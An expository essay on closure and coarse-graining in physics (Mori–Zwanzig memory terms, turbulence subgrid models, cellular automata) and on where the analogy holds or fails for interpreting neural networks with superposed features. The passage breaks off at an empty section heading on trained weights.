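# Closure in physics and in neural networks: where the analogy fails for superposed features

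## What a closed description is, and what superposition is

Physicists describe most systems without following all of their parts. An engineer predicting how fast a cup of tea cools needs the temperatures of the tea and the room, and can ignore the individual motions of more than 10²⁴ water molecules. Replacing a detailed state with fewer variables computed from it is called coarse-graining. If the current values of those variables are enough to predict their next values, the description has closure. When they are not enough, modellers use an approximate formula in place of the missing detail, and this formula is also called a "closure".

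Neural networks can be treated in the same way. A large language model carries thousands of numbers per word through dozens of layers, and nobody can make sense of them one at a time. Interpretability researchers try to explain networks by their internal parts. They describe these numbers in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that renormalisation, the physicists' theory of how a description changes with the scale of observation, can help to make such accounts trustworthy. Once an analyst has chosen a coarse description, they want a known limit on how much any change confined to the discarded part can move a chosen output. They do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict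 sense.

Networks usually represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. This overlap is an obstacle to a closed description in terms of features. The simplest response would be to treat it as small noise, as physicists often treat molecular detail. Whether that is justified depends on what closure requires and how the overlap affects the network.

### Closure

Write $x$ for the detailed state of a system and $F$ for the rule that produces the next state. Let $y = c(x)$ be the coarse variables. The description is closed if there is some rule $G$ such that, for every $x$,

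$$c(F(x)) = G(c(x)).$$

In words, running the full system for one step and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then applying the short rule $G$. This fails only when two detailed states share a coarse value but their successors do not, because $G$ would then need two different outputs for the same input.

A household has a current account and a savings account. Each year it moves a tenth of the current account into savings and a fifth of the savings into the current account, and then both accounts earn 3 per cent. The total is closed because next year's total is 1.03 times this year's, however the money is split. The current account alone is not closed, because its next balance also depends on the savings. If it holds 1,000 and savings are empty, it will hold 927 a year later; if savings hold 5,000, it will hold 1,957. The household and its rule are the same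 whether we track the total or the current account, so closure is a property of the chosen variables, and asking whether a system "is closed" makes little sense without naming them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for closed descriptions of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, mapped the block states onto fewer symbols, and checked whether the current symbols always determined the next ones. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells is mapped to 1 when all three are 1 and to 0 otherwise, the blocks follow rule 128, which soon settles down, and one step of rule 128 covers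 three steps of rule 146. They found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 automata, and could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or because they lacked computing power.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's work contains two warnings that carry over to networks. First, a description can be closed even when the detail it discards matters to the detailed system. Two rows of cells can start with matching blocks and diverge without limit in their individual cells while their blocks continue to match. Closure requires only that this difference never affects the coarse variables. Second, closure is trivial to achieve at two extremes. A coarse variable that always equals 1 closes perfectly but cannot be used to predict anything about the system. Giving every detailed state a new name also closes perfectly, but it does not simplify the description, so they do not count a lossless relabelling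 as coarse-graining.

For systems that move at random, the condition concerns probabilities. In the Ehrenfest chain, a classic model of a gas, molecules hop one at a time between two containers. The number of molecules in one container forms a closed description because every molecule is equally likely to hop next. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the general criterion, a theorem of Kemeny and Snell. When the detailed states are sorted into groups, the future group depends only on the current group, for every starting distribution, exactly when all states within a group have the same chance of moving into each of the other groups.

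*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser condition called "information closure", under which the past of the detailed system predicts the future of the coarse variables no better than their own past does. Its standard example is a script that computes c = a + b, where the result depends on a and b, and the electrons in the transistors make no difference. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses the same condition to define an emergent level. The condition is looser because predictions can use the coarse variables' history as well as their current values. For example, the current account passes the loose test but fails the strict one, because two successive balances are enough to work out what savings must contain. Here, "closure" without a qualifier means the strict, one-step formula.

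### What happens to the discarded variables

Suppose a bookkeeper can see a current account but not the savings account linked to it. The current account balance is called the resolved variable, and the savings balance is the unresolved variable. Next year's current account balance has three parts. The first follows from this year's balance. The second is money that moved into savings in earlier years and now comes back. It is called a memory term because earlier values of the resolved variable affect the present through the unresolved one. The third part comes from the money already in savings when the books opened, and physicists call it the noise term.

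The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a standard method of statistical mechanics, splits the motion of the resolved variables in this way for a very broad class of systems. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) works out each term for linear systems that an observer sees only in part, and the household is a small example. As *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* stresses, the two extra terms follow directly from the original equations of motion rather than from a modelling choice, and a modeller who simply averages the equations will in general get wrong answers. According to *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017), a modeller must therefore approximate the memory, compute it, or argue convincingly that it is negligible.

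A term called "noise" need not be random. The starting balance of the savings account is simply unknown to the bookkeeper. Treating such a term as a random process takes a further assumption. According to *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019), either the unresolved variables must move on a very different time scale from the resolved ones, or the two groups must be only weakly coupled. Then the unresolved influence resembles a sum of many uncorrelated events, and the central limit theorem applies. The first condition is scale separation, a wide gap between the speeds or sizes of what a description keeps and what it discards. In a spectrum, such as a ranked list of rates or variances, it appears as a spectral gap, where a cluster of large values is followed by a drop and then a tail of small ones.

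### Layers, features and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the activations, combines them using weights that training has set, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the result on. In residual networks and in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a block of layers does not overwrite its input. It adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. If $h_l$ is that vector at block $l$ and $f_l$ is what the block computes, then

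$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

This is the network's version of the update $F$. One block is one step, and the rule changes from step to step. The detailed state is the activation vector. In a transformer, it is the whole set of activation vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), because attention moves information between positions.

The coarse variables on offer are features, understood as directions in the space of activations. An old example comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is active with strength $a_i$, the activation vector is roughly the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its strength:

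$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

The number of features, and what should count as one, are less settled than the formula implies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully happy with any of them. They worked with the idea that a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. In physics there is usually some independent reason for the choice of variables, such as energy being conserved, but there is no comparable reason for choosing a particular list of features.

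A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to need many more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and whose vocabulary has more than 128,000 entries, each with its own output direction. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that the directions cannot all be perpendicular. It works because the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, and if only a few features are active at a time, they seldom interfere with each other much.

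This led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger network with one neuron per feature and no overlap. Their suggestion is close to a closure hypothesis, in which $G$ would be the larger network's rule and the overlap would be noise.

Coarse-graining means keeping fewer variables, but a feature list in superposition has more entries than the activation vector has numbers. The list is short only in the sense that most entries are zero on any given input, or because the analyst keeps a small part of it.

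### The readout equation

The network's later layers receive $h$, never the strengths $a_i$ themselves. The natural way to recover the strength of feature $j$ is to project $h$ onto its direction. The value this gives is the readout of feature $j$. For directions of length 1,

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is the interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its strength times its overlap with $v_j$. Features with directions perpendicular to $v_j$ have overlap 0, so they contribute nothing.

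The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and every pair has overlap cos 120° = −1/2. This is also the best arrangement Elhage and colleagues found for three equally important and equally rare features in a plane.

| Active features | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
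| 1 at strength 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | −3/4 |
| all three at strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the others are negative, so a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes the false readings. When two are active, the readout for each is half its true strength. In the third row, feature 2 is present but its readout is exactly zero. In the last row, all three features are active and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an input that contains none of them. Superposition relies on such inputs being rare.

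Analysts of a real network do not know the directions in advance. Their main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and leaving most of the dictionary unused on any one input. The analyst chooses the dictionary's size, which affects the features the SAE finds. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits, in a larger dictionary, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

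### Three ways closure can fail

Suppose first that the feature list is complete, so that $h$ equals $\sum_i a_i v_i$ exactly. The next activation vector is then $F(\sum_i a_i v_i)$, which depends only on the strengths $a_i$, because the directions $v_i$ are fixed. The full list therefore determines the next layer's activations and features, so closure holds even though the features overlap. It holds trivially, since a complete list loses no information about the activations, but this does show that superposition alone does not break closure. If closure fails, something else must be responsible, and there are three possible causes.

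(a) Features are missing from the list. In the triangle, suppose the analyst knows about only features 1 and 2, and an input activates feature 3. No feature on the list is active, but the network carries the vector $v_3$ into the next layer, and features 1 and 2 both read −1/2 with nothing on the list to explain why.

(b) The analyst lists all the features but drops the interference between them, treating the next layer's input as $a_j$ when it is actually the whole readout. In the second row of the table, the error is half the signal.

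(c) A sparse autoencoder's dictionary reproduces $h$ only approximately and leaves a remainder $r$, so $h = \sum_i a_i v_i + r$. The next layer acts on $r$ as well as on the sum.

Cases (a) and (c) overlap in practice, because a feature missing from the dictionary will often end up in the remainder $r$. But a bigger dictionary might fix (a), whereas part of $r$ may be impossible to describe as a sum of a few directions.

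In cases (a) and (c), information is missing, as the savings balance is missing from the bookkeeper's ledger, so these cases resemble unresolved variables in physics. In case (b), the list already contains everything needed to compute the interference, as if the bookkeeper could see both accounts but left out the transfers. Leaving out the interference is reasonable, since 100,000 features have about five billion pairwise overlaps, and a rule $G$ that tracked them all would hardly simplify the network. But the resulting error is an error in the short rule. Calling it noise by analogy with molecular motion needs further argument, since molecular motion counts as noise partly because nobody has the data to compute it.

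### Noise or structure

Researchers disagree about whether interference is noise or structure, and some of the disagreement is verbal, since the phrase covers three separate questions.

One is the statistical question of whether, on ordinary inputs, the interference in a feature's readout is related to whether the feature is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities. When features are rare and nearly independent, the interference is approximately uncorrelated with the signal and can fairly be called noise. But if features tend to occur together, training can arrange their directions so that the interference from one supports the readout of the other, and removing that interference discards part of the signal.

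Two networks trained separately on similar data might not end up with the same pattern of overlaps. The triangle above works equally well in any rotation, and many features can be arranged in a great many ways that work. If the pattern depends on the starting weights, it is arbitrary with respect to the data. If it recurs across training runs, something in the data or the task is producing it, and what we learn from one network applies to others trained on similar data.

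The third question, about security, is whether an optimisation procedure can find inputs on which the interference does harm. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation, that makes a network err. For example, changing a few pixels by amounts no person would notice can make a classifier label a truck as a car. Elhage and colleagues saw early on how superposition could allow this. The readout of a feature would respond only to that feature if there were no overlap, but with overlap it also responds slightly to many others, and a perturbation can exploit each of those responses.

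The total interference with a feature depends on how the other active features are chosen. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1, each with an overlap of +0.05 or −0.05 with feature $j$. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total interference is typically around 0.5 in size, because it grows with the square root of the number of features. If an attacker can choose 100 features whose overlaps are all positive, the total is 5, even though the feature directions and the size of each overlap are the same. The figure of 0.5 describes the typical case, which is behaviour averaged over a stated distribution of inputs. The figure of 5 describes the worst case, which is behaviour on the most damaging input allowed.

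So interference can look like noise on ordinary inputs, follow no pattern shared between networks, and still be entirely exploitable by someone with access to the particular network. Stevinson and colleagues saw something close to this in small networks trained on uncorrelated features, where the overlaps differed from run to run and attacks built on one network seldom worked on another. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not say it is necessary.

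The distinction between typical and worst case matters less in physics because nobody can prepare the worst case. A glass of water has molecular arrangements from which its temperature would behave absurdly, but as Rosas and colleagues remark in another context, setting the momentum of one particular molecule is almost impossible, while warming the whole glass is easy. With a neural network, by contrast, anyone can edit a single pixel of an input image. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic bound on the discarded detail reasonably achievable and would ideally like a strict one. The gap between those two bounds accounts for most of the problem when a network is under attack.

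Apart from the attacker, there are three proposed differences between networks and physical systems. A network has a few dozen discrete layers, each with its own rule, while a physical system typically runs through an enormous number of small steps under one rule, so discarded detail has far less opportunity to average out in a network. Training sets both the update rule and the feature directions, so the overlaps in a network may reflect whatever training rewarded, whereas a fluid's laws of motion were not fitted to data. Many physical closures also rely on scale separation, which has no obvious counterpart in networks. Greenspan and colleagues see hints of one in spectral gaps, but grant that a network's natural scales still have to be discovered and justified.

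## Turbulence: a physical closure without a gap between scales

The easiest physical closure to understand is that of a heavy particle in a fluid. Take a droplet of mist a thousandth of a millimetre across in still air. If something pushes it, drag brings it almost to rest within a few microseconds, and in that time tens of billions of air molecules hit it. A molecule that bounces off the droplet collides with other molecules in less than a nanosecond and soon carries no trace of the encounter. The droplet's velocity $v$ therefore follows a short rule, the Langevin equation:

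$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = -\gamma v + \xi(t).$$

Here $m$ is the droplet's mass, $\gamma v$ is the drag (the average effect of all the hits), and $\xi(t)$ is a random force whose value at one moment is independent of its value shortly afterwards. The rule works because the molecules' motion changes thousands of times faster than the droplet's velocity.

Turbulence has closures despite having no gap between scales, so the lack of an obvious gap in neural networks is not in itself a good reason to doubt that they have closures. Stirred water contains eddies of every size, from the width of the spoon down to the size at which viscosity smooths them out, and the large ones break up into smaller ones. By the standard scaling estimates, the lifetime of an eddy of size $r$ between those two extremes is proportional to $r^{2/3}$, so an eddy half as large lasts 0.63 times as long (set out in Freitas, de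 Wit and colleagues, 2026, *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*). Whatever cutoff a modeller chooses, the largest discarded eddies are nearly as big as the smallest ones kept and last nearly as long.

Modellers have to choose a cutoff between the scales they simulate and the scales they model, because simulating every scale takes so much computation. The number of variables in a full simulation grows as $Re^{9/4}$, where the Reynolds number $Re$ is the flow's typical speed times its size, divided by its viscosity. Raising $Re$ tenfold multiplies the number of variables by about 180.

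### Filtering the flow equations

Large eddy simulation computes only the large eddies by applying a filter, a local average over a chosen width, to the equations of motion and solving for the filtered velocity. The equations contain products of velocities because a fluid carries its own motion along with it, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. If two neighbouring points move at speeds 1 and 3, their average speed is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. If both points move at speed 2, the average of the squares is 4. The two flows have the same filtered velocity but evolve differently, so the filtered velocity is not closed.

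The Burgers equation, a one-dimensional toy model of a fluid, shows where the missing information goes. With $u$ for velocity, $\nu$ for viscosity and a bar for filtering, the filtered equation is

$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial t} + \frac12\frac{\partial \bar u^2}{\partial x} = \nu\frac{\partial^2 \bar u}{\partial x^2} - \frac{\partial \tau}{\partial x}, \qquad \tau = \tfrac12\left(\overline{u^2} - \bar u^2\right).$$

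Everything here except $\tau$, which engineers call the subgrid stress, depends only on the filtered velocity. When the filter keeps long waves and drops short ones, the subgrid stress contains every product of two waves in which at least one was dropped. The closure problem is to estimate this stress from the waves that remain.

The best-known estimate, the Smagorinsky model, treats the small eddies as extra viscosity that drains energy from the large eddies at a rate set by the filter width and how strongly the large-scale flow is being stretched. According to Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations Using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, most subgrid models also use only the present state of the large eddies, and assume that small scales behave like large ones, that the flow is statistically the same everywhere, and that small eddies settle quickly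 into balance with large ones. They present the Mori–Zwanzig formalism as a procedure for building coarse models of systems without scale separation, where the last assumption is hard to defend.

### The Mori–Zwanzig identity in continuous time

The household's memory and noise terms have counterparts in continuous time. Let $x$ be resolved and $y$ unresolved, with

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx - ky.$$

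Solving the second equation for $y$ and putting the answer into the first gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) + bc\int_0^t e^{-ks}\,x(t-s)\,ds + b\,e^{-kt}\,y(0).$$

The integral is the memory term. It adds up past values of $x$, each weighted by how much of its effect on $y$ remains after a time $s$. The last term is noise.

This formula also shows why a gap between scales helps. Suppose the decay rate $k$ is 1,000 per second and $x$ changes over seconds. Only the last few milliseconds of history matter, and $x$ barely changes in that time, so the integral is very nearly $x(t)/1000$. The memory term can then be replaced by one that depends only on the present value of $x$. If $k$ is 1 per second, $x$ changes about as fast as the memory fades, and the history has to stay in the equation.

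For nonlinear systems the general identity is

$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = e^{t\mathcal L}\,\mathcal P\mathcal L\,x_j(0) + \eta_j(t) + \int_0^t e^{(t-s)\mathcal L}\,\mathcal P\mathcal L\,\eta_j(s)\,ds, \qquad \eta_j(s) = e^{s\mathcal Q\mathcal L}\,\mathcal Q\mathcal L\,x_j(0).$$

The three terms in the rate of change are, in order, the Markovian, noise and memory terms.

- $x_j$ is resolved variable $j$, for instance the strength of one long wave, and $x_j(0)$ is its starting value.
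- $\mathcal L$, the Liouville operator, turns any quantity into its rate of change under the full equations.
- $e^{t\mathcal L}$ advances a quantity by a time $t$ under the full equations, so it turns $x_j(0)$ into $x_j(t)$.
- $\mathcal P$, the projection, turns a quantity into one that depends on the resolved variables alone. Parish and Duraisamy's version sets every unresolved variable to zero. $\mathcal Q$ is what the projection removes, so $\mathcal P + \mathcal Q = 1$.
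- $e^{s\mathcal Q\mathcal L}$ advances a quantity by a time $s$ under the "orthogonal dynamics", an artificial evolution that strips out the resolved part at every instant.

The Markovian term depends only on the present resolved values. A coarse simulation with no subgrid model would compute only this term. The memory term describes how the resolved variables disturb the unresolved ones at time $t-s$, and how that disturbance develops for a time $s$ and then acts back on the resolved variables.

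The identity is exact, but it does not reduce the computation, because the orthogonal dynamics is a differential equation with as many dimensions as the full system has variables. With Parish and Duraisamy's projection, the noise term is exactly zero if the unresolved waves start at zero, which happens when the coarse grid can fully resolve the initial flow. The small eddies then affect the large ones only through the memory term, so replacing them with random noise would model a term that is zero.

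### From the t-model to a fitted memory

The simplest way to avoid the orthogonal dynamics is the t-model, which Alexandre Chorin and co-workers developed. It evaluates the memory integrand at $s=0$, where the orthogonal dynamics has had no time to act, and multiplies by the elapsed time:

$$\text{memory} \approx t\; e^{t\mathcal L}\,\mathcal P\mathcal L\,\eta_j(0).$$

For the Burgers equation, the expression after $t$ describes the rate at which pairs of resolved waves create unresolved waves, and how each unresolved wave then combines with a resolved wave to act back on the resolved ones. The t-model in effect assumes that the unresolved waves have grown at their present rate since the start, without any loss.

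The t-model overestimates the memory integral when the memory fades. If the integrand decays as $e^{-s/\tau}$, the integral levels off at $\tau$ times the integrand's initial value, while the t-model's estimate keeps growing and is ten times too large by $t = 10\tau$. Panos Stinis had argued that the t-model needs a constant scaling factor. Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *A Dynamic Subgrid Scale Model for Large Eddy Simulations*, approximated the memory integrand for the Burgers equation and found that it decays by an amount that closely matches Stinis's factors. But a constant factor cannot fix the model for a flow in a steady state, such as water running through a channel under constant pressure, because the closure should not depend on the start time.

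Their replacement puts a memory length $\tau$ in place of $t$ and works it out while the simulation runs. The trick, called the Germano identity, is to filter the simulated flow a second time with a wider filter. The eddies between the two filters are unresolved for the wider one, but the simulation contains them, so it can compute exactly how they affect the larger eddies. Call this known effect $D$. Let $K$ be the model's expression for the actual filter (the formula above without its factor $t$), and $\bar K$ the same expression for the wider filter. The two levels agree if

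$$\tau K = \bar\tau \bar K + D,$$

up to a constant that drops out of the final model. There are two unknown memory lengths, $\tau$ and $\bar\tau$, so the method needs one more relation. In the full simulations of all three kinds of flow that they studied, the memory length grew as the resolution $N$ fell, roughly as $1/N^{1.5}$. Halving the resolution thus multiplies the memory length by about 2.8, and for a second filter with half the resolution

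$$\tau = \frac{D}{K - 2.8\,\bar K}.$$

In practice no single $\tau$ satisfies this for every wave, so they choose the value that gives the right total energy transfer out of the largest eddies.

The procedure uses eddies just above the cut to infer the behavior of eddies just below it. The droplet's closure doesn't require this inference, because its molecules move so fast that only their average effect matters.

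### How well the closure works

Parish and Duraisamy compared the dynamic model with full simulations. In the table, $Re_\lambda$ is a Reynolds number based on eddies of intermediate size, and $Re_\tau$ is one based on friction at the walls. The dynamic Smagorinsky model sets the Smagorinsky model's coefficient with the same two-filter trick.

| Flow | Full simulation | Coarse simulation | Performance of the dynamic memory model |
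|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation with a shock | 1,024 waves | 16 waves | Energy decay and subgrid effect both accurate |
| Decaying turbulence, $Re_\lambda \approx 65$ | 512³ | 64³ | Better than dynamic Smagorinsky on energy and its spread over scales |
| Decaying turbulence, $Re_\lambda \approx 75$ | 512³ | 64³ | Removes too little energy at first, then improves |
| Decaying turbulence, $Re_\lambda \approx 164$ | 1,024³ | 64³ | Worse than dynamic Smagorinsky, better than no model |
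| Decaying turbulence, $Re_\lambda \approx 164$ | 1,024³ | 128³ | Better than on the 64³ grid |
| Channel flow, $Re_\tau$ = 180, 395 and 590 | Published data | 32 points in each direction along the walls, 64 to 192 across | Average velocity slightly too high |

In the decaying flows, the fitted memory length grew roughly in proportion to time, which explains why a rescaled t-model had worked for those flows. In the channel, it stayed at 2.2 to 2.5 in the usual units for wall flows, and the t-model cannot reproduce a memory length that does not grow.

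The model did worse as the grid became coarser. Parish and Duraisamy traced this to its assumption that the whole memory integral is closely correlated with its value at $s=0$. This correlation fell as the Reynolds number rose and as they discarded more of the flow. The model still matched the true subgrid effect point by point better than dynamic Smagorinsky did at every resolution, including where Smagorinsky gave the better energy decay. A closure can apparently remove about the right amount of energy while getting the subgrid effect wrong at individual points.

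Memory helps most when small eddies are not yet in balance with large ones. The other 2016 paper includes the Taylor–Green vortex, a smooth, regular flow that breaks up into turbulence. At the start there are no small eddies, so the correct subgrid stress is zero, but the Smagorinsky model removes energy from the first moment. On a 32³ grid, a model with a fixed memory length tracked the energy loss in full simulations on 128³ and 256³ grids well. In ordinary decaying turbulence, where the Smagorinsky assumptions fit, Parish and Duraisamy found the two models comparable.

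### Learned memory in recent work

More recent models learn the memory term from data instead of deriving it. Two of them follow tracers, idealised weightless particles that the flow carries along. A tracer's acceleration is hard to predict because turbulence occasionally produces accelerations far too large to fit a bell curve.

*Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a particle's next acceleration from its recent accelerations and the recent velocity gradients around it. During training, the network predicted only half a Kolmogorov time ahead (a Kolmogorov time is the lifetime of the smallest eddies). Over runs more than a hundred times as long, the mean square of the acceleration was within 2 per cent of the true value, and the mean fourth power, which depends heavily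 on rare violent events, was within 14 per cent. A network of the same size without memory did worse, particularly at reproducing how acceleration at one moment relates to acceleration later, and making it larger hardly helped. Predictions of individual paths were accurate for only about one Kolmogorov time, as expected in a chaotic flow.

Freitas and colleagues extended the approach to thousands of particles that influence one another's predicted motion. Without memory, their model badly underestimated the frequency of extreme accelerations. With five memory terms, it came close to the full simulation. It also reproduced how pairs of particles separate and how clusters of four deform, though it somewhat overestimated how often pairs separate very quickly. Neither tracer model includes the noise term, so their extreme events come from deterministic rules that use the past. This fits poorly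 with the expectation that discarded detail shows up as random noise.

The evidence from whole flow fields is more mixed. Armegioiu (2026), in *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts*, added a memory state to a generative model that predicts two-dimensional gas flows step by step. Memory made no real difference to single-step predictions. In a flow where a shock wave hits the boundary between two gases, the relative error after 20 steps was 0.71 with memory and 1.25 without. On a second benchmark, memory reduced the error by only 1 to 5 per cent, and all the errors were above 1, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere if the error is relative to the size of the true flow. The 10-step runs of the first flow also ended with larger errors than the 20-step runs, so the claim that memory helps more in longer runs needs more testing.

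None of the three is a subgrid model for three-dimensional large eddy simulation, but their results agree with the 2016 work that a description without scale separation can use its own past to recover much of what it discards.

### What turbulence has instead of a gap

Turbulence has no spectral gap, yet engineers have usable closures for it, so a missing gap is not enough to separate networks from physics. Greenspan and colleagues look for such gaps in networks, and finding one would still help. The turbulence closures are approximate, and researchers test them mostly on energies and statistics from ordinary starting flows. Nobody in these studies searched for the starting flow that would make the closure fail worst, so the successes show only that the closures work in typical cases.

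Four properties of turbulence make closure possible without the gap between scales that the droplet relies on, and these are the properties to look for in a network.

Every wave in a flow has a wavelength, so scales can be ordered by size. This order provides a natural place to cut and makes some cuts coarser than others. Parish and Duraisamy note that their method needs equations that separate naturally into resolved and unresolved parts. A list of features does not come with a natural order of this kind.

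Energy transfer between scales is mostly local, meaning that an eddy exchanges energy mainly with eddies of similar size. A much larger eddy carries it along without deforming it much, and the pushes of much smaller eddies largely cancel across its width. The eddies just above the cut therefore carry information about the flow just below it. In a network, the corresponding condition would be that discarded features act mainly on features close to them in whatever ordering the analyst has found.

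Turbulence is approximately scale-invariant, meaning that roughly the same power laws hold at every size between the largest and smallest eddies. This lets the dynamic procedure carry a relation from one filter to another. Freitas and colleagues explain that the invariance is not exact because velocity differences fluctuate more wildly at small scales, which shows most in rare events. For a similar procedure to work on a neural network, some statistic of its features would have to change in a regular way as the analyst keeps fewer of them.

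**The fluid obeys the same equation at every place and time.** A modeller can therefore fit a memory length by averaging over the whole flow, and a network trained on half a Kolmogorov time can run for a hundred. Each layer of a trained network has its own weights, so this condition is the most doubtful of the four.

Some of these properties weaken near solid walls. An eddy cannot be much larger than its distance from the wall, so the eddies that carry most of the energy shrink as the wall gets closer. A filter that discards only minor eddies in the middle of a channel therefore discards the main ones near the wall. The flow's statistics there also vary with position and direction, even though its equation has not changed. Engineers either refine the grid near the wall, which can take almost as much computation as a full simulation, or add a separate model for that region.

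The channel tests largely avoided this problem. Parish and Duraisamy coarse-grained only in the two directions parallel to the walls, and they say they did not address how coarse-graining affects the conditions at the wall. They also left pressure out of the subgrid model, because walls make its effect much harder to derive. At $Re_\tau = 180$, their model slightly overpredicted the velocity fluctuations in the flow direction near the wall, and they could not explain why.

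## Residual networks read as differential equations

The turbulence closures describe how a flow changes in time, so applying them to a network requires treating depth as time. This looks plausible because the residual update is $x_{n+1} = x_n + f_n(x_n)$, where $x_n$ is the residual stream at block $n$ of $N$.

Now take a differential equation $dx/ds = \varphi(x, s)$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve it numerically, computes the rate of change, holds it fixed for a short interval $1/N$, moves, and computes it again:

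$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N}\,\varphi\left(x_n, \frac{n}{N}\right).$$

The formulas agree if $f_n$ equals $\varphi/N$, and $s$ is then the fraction of the depth that the input has passed through.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues built an architecture on this resemblance in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), a network computes $\varphi$ and a standard equation solver determines the steps, so the model has no fixed list of layers. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) describes neural ODEs as the continuous limit of residual networks. But an ordinary residual network isn't trained to have this limit, and may not have it.

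### What a continuous limit requires

The updates must shrink as the network gets deeper, so that twice as many layers take steps half as long. The rule must also vary smoothly with depth, so that neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bound the gap between a network with updates $\varphi/N$ and the differential equation:

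$$\left\|x_n - x(n/N)\right\| \le \frac{e^{L}-1}{2L}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N}.$$

Here $L$ limits how strongly $\varphi$ responds to a change in the state, and $C_N$ is the fastest rate at which $\varphi$ changes along the trajectory. If $\varphi$ varies smoothly, $C_N$ stays bounded and the gap shrinks as $1/N$. If each layer's rule differs from the previous layer's by a fixed amount, $\varphi$ has to change by that amount within an interval of $1/N$, so $C_N$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the gap need not shrink.

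Two $N$-layer networks, each with a single number as its state, can both turn 0 into 1. The smooth network adds $1/N$ at every layer. The jagged network adds 0.75 at odd layers and subtracts $0.75 - 2/N$ at even ones, so each pair of layers gains $2/N$.

| Layers | Smooth: state halfway, and one layer later | Jagged: state halfway, and one layer later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5, then 0.625 | 0.5, then 1.25 |
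| 16 | 0.5, then 0.563 | 0.5, then 1.25 |
| 32 | 0.5, then 0.531 | 0.5, then 1.25 |

As depth increases, the smooth network's path approaches the line $x = s$. The jagged network also ends at 1, but its state halfway through is 0.5 or 1.25, depending on which of two neighbouring layers we look at. Adding layers doesn't bring these two values closer, so the path doesn't converge to a continuous curve. Recording only every second layer would fix this, but only because the pattern repeats every two layers.

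If the jagged network instead adds $3/N$ at odd layers and subtracts $1/N$ at even ones, its path approaches the line $x = s$ as $N$ grows, because the zigzags shrink. However large $N$ is, odd layers still move at a rate of 3 and even layers at a rate of $-1$, so the line's rate of 1 describes the average of two neighbouring layers but neither layer individually.

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that averaging of this kind occurs in a broad class of networks whose layers start from independent random weights and whose updates scale as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of layers. After a fixed number of training steps, the network is within about $1/N + 1/\sqrt{NM}$ of a differential equation, where $M$ is the number of units (neurons or attention heads) per layer. For one common type of block, Chizat also tracks the width $D$ of the residual stream, and the second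 term becomes $\sqrt{D/(NM)}$. If $M = D$, this term is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.18 for 32 layers before multiplying by an unknown constant, and halving it takes four times as many layers. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) reports that if the weights are independent but the updates scale as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the differences between layers no longer average out, and the limit is a stochastic equation with a random term at every depth.

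### What trained weights look like

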